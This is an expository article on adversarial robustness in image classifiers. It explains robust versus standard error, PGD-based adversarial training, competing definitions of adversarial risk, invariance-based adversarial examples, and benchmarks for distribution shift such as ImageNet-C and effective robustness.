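# Robust and Standard Generalization in Adversarially Trained Models, and What Adversarial Robustness Means

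## Standard error, robust error and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to cause mistakes. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable values called weights. Such a network can label nearly all new photographs correctly and still fail on altered copies that look the same to a person.

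Attackers were evading simpler classifiers long before that. By 2004, spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to get past filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) gave a general method for such attacks based on gradients, which the next part explains. At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the same weakness in deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". For every network and image they tried, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training images, so the problem was not specific to one training run.

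### Standard error

Theory models examples as pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label, drawn at random from a fixed data distribution D. Engineers set a network's weights using one sample of pairs, the training data, and use a separate sample, the test data, to measure how well the trained classifier does on new examples. Much of the evidence on robustness comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers.

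The standard error of a classifier f is its probability of mislabelling a fresh example:

$$\text{standard error}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right, and E is the average over draws from D. Nobody knows D exactly, so in practice researchers estimate this probability with the share of test inputs that f gets wrong, and they use the same name for both. Standard accuracy is the share f gets right, which many papers call clean or natural accuracy.

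The number of mistakes is a poor guide during training, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change it. Training instead uses a loss, a number that varies smoothly with the weights and grows as the answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives about 2.30. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Ordinary training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient, which lowers the average loss on the training data. Attackers use the gradient with respect to the input values, which can be calculated in the same way.

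### Perturbation sets and distances

Any definition of robustness has to limit the attacker, because an attacker who could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck could produce any label. The limit is a perturbation set U(x), which contains the inputs that the attacker may substitute for the input x. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, requires only that this set contain at least one input. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, list the most common choice, every input within some distance ε (epsilon) of x, as well as small rotations and shifts of the image.

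Researchers mostly measure that distance in one of two ways. For a change δ with components δ₁ to δ_d,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ distance ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance.

Many papers use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps, roughly 3 percent of the full range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because colour values can't fall below zero. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard, 98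 of which are in the CIFAR-10 setting with this budget.

The usual ℓ2 budget for the same images is 0.5, which permits different attacks. An attack can change a single colour value by 0.4 and stay within this budget, although the change far exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A model that is robust under one distance may therefore not be robust under the other. Both distances only roughly approximate what a person would notice, and they are popular largely because they are easy to compute with.

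### Why small changes add up

It is not obvious that moving each value by 3 percent should matter at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs nothing more than a weighted sum. Take a classifier that computes a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d and answers "cat" when the score is positive. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε, and who wants the score as high as possible, raises every input whose weight is positive and lowers every input whose weight is negative, each by the full ε. The score then moves by

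$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|) = \epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.03 per input, the attacker can shift the score by 0.03 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.92, even though each input contributes only 0.0003. If the scores of ordinary pictures mostly lie within 0.5 of zero, the attacker can flip nearly all of the labels.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a coin flip decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.03, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.0003 × √3072, or 0.017, some 55 times less than under attack. The gap grows with the number of inputs, because the attacker's effect is proportional to that number while the effect of noise is proportional to its square root. Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are consistent with this. Tailored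 changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network.

It is less clear how far a linear account applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats the loss as exactly linear around x and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6 percent error had 99 percent error under this attack, with ε at 0.25. A nonlinear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the attacked images, so the linear approximation was accurate enough there to produce an effective attack. It reveals less of the vulnerability of networks that have had some adversarial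 training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports one such CIFAR-10 network, which kept 56.1 percent accuracy against the single linear step but only 45.8 percent against an attack that took 20 smaller steps and recomputed the gradient at each one.

### Robust error

Robust error replaces the single input in the definition of standard error with the worst member of its perturbation set:

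$$\text{robust error}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(z)\neq y\}\Big]$$

An input counts as an error if f mislabels even one permitted version of it, for example if f labels a million versions of a cat correctly and one as a truck. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which f labels every permitted version correctly. The formula compares f's label for each version with y, the label of the original input. This makes sense as long as the permitted set is too small to turn a cat into something else. Other definitions of a successful attack drop that assumption.

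Robust error is never below standard error when each input belongs to its own perturbation set. If f mislabels the unmodified x, then U(x) contains an input that f gets wrong, so the maximum in the bracket is also 1. The worst-case error is therefore at least as large as the ordinary error for every pair (x, y), and averaging preserves the order. Distance-based sets always satisfy the condition because x is at distance zero from itself. The inequality could fail if the set held only versions of x rotated by ten degrees. For the same reason, enlarging the perturbation set can raise robust error but never lower it, so a robust accuracy reported without its distance and budget means very little.

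Measuring standard error on a test set takes one prediction per image. Checking every allowed version of an image to find the robust error is infeasible, because there are too many. Under the 8/255 budget, each of an image's 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 whole-number settings, so the number of versions can have nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images on which it succeeds. The attack may miss versions that would fool the model, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true value. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0 percent robust accuracy against a seven-step attack and 45.8 percent against the 20-step version, with the same weights and budget. Researchers have largely settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, for comparing models.

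### Adversarial training

Researchers began training on adversarial examples soon after discovering them. Szegedy and colleagues mixed them into the training data, but finding each one took a lot of computation. Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea practical with their one-step attack. Training with it cut an MNIST network's error on attacked images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Both groups were at least as interested in the slight drop in standard error on digits that adversarial training also produced.

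The present form dates from the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues, who stated the goal as a single optimization problem and derived the method from it. On a training set of n examples, with weights θ and loss L, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the change to the image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. In practice the two alternate. The program takes a small batch of training images, attacks each one using the current weights, and then updates the weights as in ordinary training, but with the attacked images in place of the originals and the labels unchanged. It then attacks the next batch using the updated weights.

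Danskin's theorem justifies alternating between attacks and weight updates under certain conditions. The gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input, so the weight update can ignore how the attack would shift as the weights change. Neural networks violate these conditions because their loss is not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. The case for the procedure is therefore empirical, based on the loss on attacked training images falling steadily in practice.

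The standard attack for the inner problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Return any value that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
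5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the final image.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big[x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big]$$

with Π for the projection. (The loss goes up, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.) Consider one colour value of 120 with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. The random start puts it at 125. A positive gradient takes it to 127, and another would take it to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the other pixels have meanwhile changed enough to turn this gradient negative, the next step brings the value down to 126. A one-step attack can never make that sort of correction.

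For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Practice has changed little since then. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten steps of the same size and the same budget. Each step needs its own gradient computation, so a weight update with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Attacks with fewer steps need less computation, but training on them can fail to make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method at this budget, the networks adapted to the narrow range of examples it produces and had no robustness against PGD.

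To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss, the same team restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The experiment cannot rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss.

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3 percent standard accuracy and 45.8 percent robust accuracy. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6 percent standard accuracy and, at the same budget, 75.28 percent robust accuracy against AutoAttack.

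### Four differences that are easy to confuse

People use "the robustness gap" to describe more than one of the large differences in accuracy that adversarial training produces. To tell them apart, suppose adversarial training yields a network with 98 percent standard accuracy and 88 percent robust accuracy on its training images, and 85 percent standard and 50 percent robust accuracy on test images. Suppose also that a network of the same design has 95 percent standard accuracy on the test images after ordinary training.

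| Quantity | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Robust generalization gap | robust test error 50 − robust training error 12 | 38 points |
| Standard generalization gap | standard test error 15 − standard training error 2 | 13 points |
| Difference between standard and robust test accuracy | 85 − 50 | 35 points |
| Accuracy cost | 95 − 85 | 10 points |

The robust generalization gap measures how much of the robustness achieved in training fails to carry over to new images. It compares the same network under the same attack on training images and on new ones. The 35-point difference is between results on new images with and without an attack. The loss in standard accuracy compares two networks without any attack.

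These quantities can change independently, so a small robust generalization gap is good only if robust accuracy is also high. If the robust accuracy on training images were 56 percent instead of 88, the gap would shrink from 38 points to 6, but the network would do no better on any test image. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has no generalization gap of either kind on CIFAR-10, because the ten categories are equally common. No attack changes its answer, so its standard and robust accuracy are both 10 percent, and its standard accuracy is 85 points below that of the network with standard training.

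Papers define these terms differently. Mądry, Lala and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization*, define both generalization gaps using loss instead of error rate, so their gaps are not in percentage points. Luo and colleagues subtract robust test accuracy from robust training accuracy, which gives the same number as subtracting robust training error from robust test error. *Ignition Phase* (2025) uses "adversarial generalization error" to mean the expected worst-case loss on new data, which is not a gap. The drop in accuracy also depends on the ordinary network chosen for comparison. For the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, Bunzel found an average drop of 12.0 points compared with the best ordinary classifier on record and 7.6 points compared with one of the same or a closely related design.

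## Three definitions of an error under attack

Robust error compares a classifier's answer on an altered input with the correct label of the original input. Other papers compare the answer with a different label, and the choice can reverse which of two classifiers counts as more robust. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions then in use by this label. For a classifier f, let c be the function that gives every input its true label and z a member of the perturbation set U(x). The risk under each definition is the probability that a random x has at least one z that counts as an error:

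$$\text{Prediction change:}\quad \Pr_x\big[\exists z\in U(x):\ f(z)\neq f(x)\big]$$

$$\text{Corrupted instance:}\quad \Pr_x\big[\exists z\in U(x):\ f(z)\neq c(x)\big]$$

$$\text{Error region:}\quad \Pr_x\big[\exists z\in U(x):\ f(z)\neq c(z)\big]$$

Corrupted-instance risk is robust error with c(x) in place of y. The error region is the set of inputs that f mislabels, so under the third definition an attacker succeeds by moving x into that set.

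### When the definitions agree

The three risks are equal under two assumptions. First, the classifier is right on the original input, so f(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. Second, the attacker cannot change the true class, so c(z) = c(x) for every permitted z, and corrupted instance and error region are the same test. Diochnos and colleagues call this second assumption "truth proximity".

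If the classifier is wrong on the original input, prediction change can miss the mistake. A classifier that answers "wolf" for a photograph of a dog, and for every permitted version of it, has made no error under this definition. The damage is limited, though. When f(x) is wrong, corrupted instance counts an error before any attack, and when f(x) is right the two definitions agree. As long as the attacker may also leave the input alone, it follows that

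$$\text{prediction change} \;\le\; \text{corrupted instance} \;\le\; \text{prediction change} + \text{standard error}$$

For a classifier with 5 percent standard error, the two risks are therefore at most 5 points apart.

No similar limit applies when an edit can change the true class, and the corrupted-instance definition can then be too strict or too lenient, depending on the input. Suppose a spammer edits a message until it is harmless and the filter lets it through. The filter is right, but its decision counts as an error under this definition because the original message was spam. If someone instead edits a harmless newsletter into a scam and the filter still lets it through, the filter is wrong, but its decision doesn't count as an error.

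### Two random bits

The three definitions can give completely different results even in a very small example. Each input consists of two random bits, its true label is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the attacker may flip one bit or leave the input alone. One classifier labels every input correctly. The other always outputs 0, so it mislabels only the input 11 and has a standard error of 1/4. The table shows whether the attacker can cause an error from each of the four equally likely inputs.

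| Input | True label | Perfect: prediction change | Perfect: corrupted instance | Perfect: error region | Always 0: prediction change | Always 0: corrupted instance | Always 0: error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 01 | 0 | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 10 | 0 | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 11 | 1 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
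| **Risk** | | **3/4** | **3/4** | **0** | **0** | **1/4** | **3/4** |

Flipping the first bit of the input 01 gives 11, and the perfect classifier changes its answer from 0 to 1. The new answer is correct because the true label has also changed, but it is an error under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. The classifier that ignores its input still answers 0 on 11, which is a mistake but is an error only under the error-region definition. This classifier is more robust than the perfect one under the first two definitions and less robust under the third.

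The example is extreme because one flip alters half of the input and can change the true label of three inputs out of four. A stricter definition, which Diochnos and colleagues trace to Suggala and colleagues, counts an error only if the answer differs from both c(x) and c(z). Under this definition, the perfect classifier has a risk of 0 and the constant one has a risk of 1/4, the same as their standard errors. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses a closely related rule that counts only alterations that keep the true label. The two rules are equivalent when there are two labels.

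### Constant and exact in the ball

Learning theorists often use other names for the same definitions. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball", because f must give the single label c(x) to every input in the ball, which is the set of inputs within the attacker's budget of x. They call error-region risk "exact in the ball", because f must match c at every input in the ball. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) uses the name "true label loss" for the exact version.

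Zero risk under one of these definitions does not guarantee zero risk under the other. The perfect two-bit classifier has an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0 but a constant-in-the-ball risk of 3/4. The reverse can happen when the data form two distant clusters and the true boundary cuts through the balls around some points of one cluster. A classifier whose boundary runs midway between the clusters can have zero constant-in-the-ball risk, but its exact-in-the-ball risk is above zero because it mislabels the inputs between the two boundaries and the attacker can reach some of them.

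A later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023), generalized the two-bit result. The true label is 1 when k chosen bits of a random string are all 1, and the attacker can flip one bit. The perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of (k + 1)/2^k, while the classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of 1/2^k. For k = 2, these are the 3/4 and 1/4 in the table. The perfect classifier does worse for every k, but at k = 10 the risks are only about 1.1 and 0.1 percent, so its disadvantage matters little unless attacks often change the true label.

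In the parity problem, the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so flipping any single bit changes it. The perfect classifier therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, while a constant classifier has a risk of one half.

### How far apart the measures can be

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on rules of this "all chosen bits are 1" kind, which are called monotone conjunctions. Besides risk they measured robustness, the average number of bits an attacker must flip to cause an error. Suppose the true rule uses |c| bits and the classifier has learned a rule with |f| bits. On uniformly random strings, robustness is

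- |f|/2 + 2^(−|f|) under prediction change,
- between |f|/4 and |f| + 1/2 under corrupted instance,
- between m/16 and m + 1 under error region, where m is the smaller of |f| and |c|, or infinite if the learned rule is exactly right.

The first two measures grow with the length of the learned rule, even if the true rule is short.

Their experiment with a textbook algorithm, FIND-S, produced this situation. The algorithm starts with the rule that all 100 bits must be 1 and drops any bit that is 0 in a training example labelled 1. When the true rule requires 20 or more bits to be 1, fewer than one random string in a million has the label 1. The 7,232 training examples almost never include such a string, so the algorithm returns its starting rule. That rule's standard error is below 0.01 percent because it and the true rule both label nearly every string 0.

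Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, this classifier has a robustness of about 50 flips. A typical string has 50 zeros, and the attacker must turn them all into 1s before the learned rule outputs 1. Error-region robustness is only about |c|/2, or 10 flips for a 20-bit true rule, about a fifth as many. Turning the ten or so relevant zeros into 1s makes the true label 1, while the classifier still outputs 0. The gap was much smaller for a second algorithm, which learned rules of at most eight bits. None of its rules was longer than the true one, so |f| equaled m.

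For the error-region definition, the paper also proves a limit on robustness that holds for every classifier and every true labelling when the inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings. If the standard error is 1 percent and n is large, an attacker can raise the error to 50 percent by flipping about 1.17√n bits of an input, and to 99 percent by flipping about 2.34√n. With 10,000-bit inputs, reaching 50 percent takes about 117 flips, a little over 1 percent of the bits.

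The constant comes from the bell curve. The number of 1s in a random string averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Suppose the classifier is wrong on exactly the 1 percent of strings with the fewest 1s. These strings have at least 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.17√n, fewer 1s than average. An attacker can reach this error region from any string with n/2 or fewer 1s, which is half of all strings, by turning at most about 1.17√n of its 1s into 0s. The isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the geometry of bit strings, shows that no other error region of the same size is harder to reach.

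The result does not apply to a classifier with no errors, because such a classifier has no error region. It also does not apply directly to images, which are nothing like uniformly random strings, as the paper notes.

### Why measurements use the original label

Computing error-region risk requires the true label of every altered input an attack tries. An attack that takes 20 steps on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images produces 200,000 altered images, and nobody has labelled them. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) gives the lack of such labels as the reason error-region risk usually cannot be measured. It uses the corrupted-instance definition instead, which needs only the labels of the original images, and the test set contains those. It rejects prediction change as a measure of overall performance because a network that always gives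 the same wrong answer would get a perfect score.

Adversarial training has the same problem, which is why it keeps the original labels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes label preservation as a subtle assumption of the standard formulation. How safe this assumption is depends on the data and the perturbation budget. Gourdeau points out that boats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are well separated, but that a handwritten 3 can easily become an 8.

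### Images whose class changes inside the ball

Research on altered images had mostly looked for networks whose output changes when a person would ignore the alteration. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for the opposite fault, where the output stays the same despite a change that a person would consider decisive. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input altered so that its true class changes but the network's output does not. The more familiar kind, where the output changes but the true class does not, is called sensitivity-based or perturbation-based.

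To find such inputs, they built an invertible network, which can be run backwards from its output to the image. Only a small part of the output determines the class. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, that part is 1,000 numbers. They took those numbers from one photograph and the rest of the output from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network's error on ImageNet was 29.5 percent, slightly lower than the 30.4 percent of ResNet18, a common design. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on ResNet152, which is not invertible.

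Another experiment shows how training can produce this kind of blindness. The team added one pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position indicated the class. A standard network made no errors on the training images, but its error was 73.8 percent on test images without the pixel. The pixel alone was enough to classify every training image correctly, so ordinary training did little to make the network use the digit's shape as well.

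These attacks put no limit on the size of the change, so they don't show whether the true class can change inside the small balls used to measure robustness. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) addresses that question with a deliberately crude example, a digit classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most digit pixels are already close to black or white, so changes of less than 0.5 rarely affect the resulting image, and the classifier is highly robust by the usual measure. But an attacker can draw a different digit in shades of grey that the first step erases.

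Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then tested real robust models on MNIST, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Their program took a test digit and searched the training images of other classes for a close match, allowing for small rotations, shifts and similar changes. It then moved the digit's pixel values towards that match as far as the budget allowed. It did not use any model. One author also altered 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit.

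Forty people then labelled the images, with unaltered digits mixed in. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a label other than the original. None of the unaltered digits met that threshold.

| Budget and method | Images whose class changed for people |
|---|---|
| 0.3, program | 21% |
| 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| 0.4, program | 37% |
| 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The second assumption therefore often fails at budgets that were standard for this dataset. The program's success rate at a budget of 0.4 was low because its search was weak, since a person with an image editor succeeded more than twice as often.

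The team next checked how often models agreed with the new human labels, using only images on which people had changed their answer. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed on 33 percent of these images, and a network adversarially trained for that budget agreed on none. At 0.4, which is beyond the second network's training budget, the figures were 51 and 16 percent. The samples are small and were selected because their class had changed, but the pattern also appeared across networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

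The clearest case is a model by Zhang and colleagues that is mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on at least 87 percent of MNIST test images under any change within a budget of 0.4. On all 100 of the program's images at that budget, including the unsuccessful ones, the model gave the original label 96 percent of the time and agreed with people 63 percent of the time. On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees low corrupted-instance risk, which on these images requires wrong answers.

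Changing the budget would not fully remove the conflict. Suppose the nearest image of another class lies at distance 0.35 from a digit, while some harmless alterations of the digit lie at distance 0.5. A network robust only up to 0.3 may fail on the harmless alterations, but one robust up to 0.5 must mislabel the image at 0.35. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer than images of other classes would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

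It is unclear how much of this carries over to CIFAR-10, where the usual budget of 8/255 is about a tenth of the smaller MNIST budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Both changes are at least three times the usual budget, so true class changes should be much rarer at 8/255 than in the MNIST experiments. Later human tests still found some attacked images that no longer show their original class.

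Training on examples of both kinds helps somewhat. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the MNIST comparison with 100 hand-made invariance-based images from the 2020 study. Adversarial training raised accuracy on PGD-attacked digits from 0 to 88.9 percent and lowered accuracy on the hand-made images from 80.0 to 57.9 percent. Adding 500 human-labeled invariance-based images to the adversarial training resulted in 79.0 percent accuracy on the attacked digits and 71.0 percent on the hand-made images.

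The labels had to come from people. Rauter and colleagues also retrained an ordinary network on the same kind of images, but labelled each one according to how the program had made it. The network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9 percent, whereas with human labels it stayed at 95.0 percent.

### The case for each definition

Prediction change is defined without labels, so an engineer can measure it on any inputs a system receives in use, and a theorist can study it without assuming that a true labelling exists. The obvious objection is that a constant classifier has zero prediction-change risk however inaccurate it is. Reporting standard error alongside prediction-change risk largely answers this, because the sum of the two is an upper bound on corrupted-instance risk. However, the sum does not account for cases where a prediction stayed the same but should have changed.

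Corrupted instance needs only pairs of inputs and labels, so it can be estimated from an ordinary labelled test set. It also works when there is no true labelling function, for instance when people disagree about a blurred photograph. However, it can penalize a perfect classifier. Its defenders can reply that this happens only if the perturbation set contains inputs of another class, which is a fault in the choice of set. That reply is convincing for small budgets on well-separated classes, but not for MNIST at 0.4. It is also incomplete, because Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained with much smaller budgets lost some agreement with people.

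Gourdeau and colleagues and Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because users want a correct answer on the input the system receives. A perfect classifier always has zero risk under this definition. Besides the missing labels, its main difficulty is that it can require knowledge that no amount of data provides. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the first two bits of every input are equal, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. The two rules agree on all possible data, so a learner can reach zero standard error without knowing which is correct. An attacker who flips one of the two bits produces an input on which the rules disagree. Any classifier the learner chooses therefore has an error-region risk of at least one half under one of the two rules.

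The corrupted-instance definition doesn't require this, because it never refers to the true label of an altered input. Its difficulty in this example is that flipping the bit that matters changes the true label, so a classifier can have zero corrupted-instance risk only if it still recovers the original label. A majority vote does this if the input has a third bit that, before the attack, always equals the first two.

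## Robustness as stability under distribution shift

Robust error assumes an attacker who picks the worst permitted change to each input. People also call a classifier robust when nobody is attacking it, if it stays accurate on data that differ from its training data. Let P be the distribution that produced the training data and Q the distribution the classifier meets in use. The harm done by the shift is the difference

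$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]\;-\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

A classifier with 5 percent error on P and 20 percent error on Q loses 15 points of accuracy when the distribution shifts from P to Q. This difference is not a generalization gap, because researchers estimate both errors on test data. As with a generalization gap, a small difference is good only if the error on Q is also low.

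The choice of Q determines how demanding the definition is. Random corruptions are the easiest shifts to produce, because a program can add noise, blur or artificial fog to images from P without regard to the classifier. Natural shifts occur when someone collects new photographs, perhaps with another camera or in another country, and nobody can specify exactly how they differ from the old ones. An adversary who knows the classifier can create a Q by replacing each image with the permitted version on which the classifier performs worst. The error on that distribution is the robust error, so it is an upper bound on the error under any shift that keeps each input inside its perturbation set.

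### Scoring random corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption test. It applies 15 corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five severity levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the test is meant to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar changes.

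Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so the scoring adjusts for difficulty by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s,c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it compares how much corruption raises the two networks' error rates.

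A network can do better than AlexNet on mCE but worse on relative mCE. ResNet-50, a later network, had 23.9 percent error on clean images, against AlexNet's 43.5 percent. Its mCE was 76.7 percent, which means it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. But its relative mCE was 105.0 percent, which means corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Its advantage on corrupted images came from its lower error on clean ones.

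Hendrycks and Dietterich also created a benchmark, ImageNet-P, for an average-case version of the prediction-change definition. It contains sequences in which an image moves, tilts or brightens a little at a time, and the score is how often the predicted label changes between neighbouring frames. When the image's scale changed gradually, ResNet-18's predicted label changed at 15.6 percent of the steps.

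Corruption scores can depend on details a person would hardly notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network trained on noisy images against the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The network classified 57 percent of the images correctly when their program added the noise directly, but only 10 percent of the published ImageNet-C files, which had also gone through light JPEG compression.

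Newer models have made ImageNet-C less informative. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a harder successor, LAION-C, whose creators argue that ImageNet-C is often no longer a real distribution shift for models trained on web-scale data. Scoring has also become simpler. The *RobustBench* leaderboard, described by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks models by plain average accuracy over corruption types and severities, and lists worst-case accuracy under attack separately.

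### Scoring natural shifts

ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues collected to reproduce the original. According to the 2025 survey, many network designs lose roughly 11 to 14 percent accuracy on it, but the ranking of models hardly changes. A model that does better than others on the new images may therefore simply be more accurate on both sets.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a score that allows for this. Suppose model A falls from 80 to 75 percent accuracy and model B from 90 to 76. B is still ahead after the shift, although it lost 14 points and A lost only 5. Their measure subtracts the accuracy that an ordinary model with the same score on the old test set would have on the new one:

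$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big)$$

To find β, they converted each accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)), plotted the old and new values for 78 ordinary ImageNet models, and fitted a straight line. For ImageNetV2, the line accounted for essentially all of the variation between these models.

A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the old and the new images. Suppose ordinary training gives 76 percent accuracy on the old images and 64 on the new ones, and a robust training method gives 60 and 52. If the line predicts 47 percent on the new images for a model that scores 60 on the old ones, the robust model has an effective robustness of 5 points, but it is still 12 points less accurate on the new images than the ordinary model. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy on the new images relative robustness,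 which is −12 points here, and they consider a method useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

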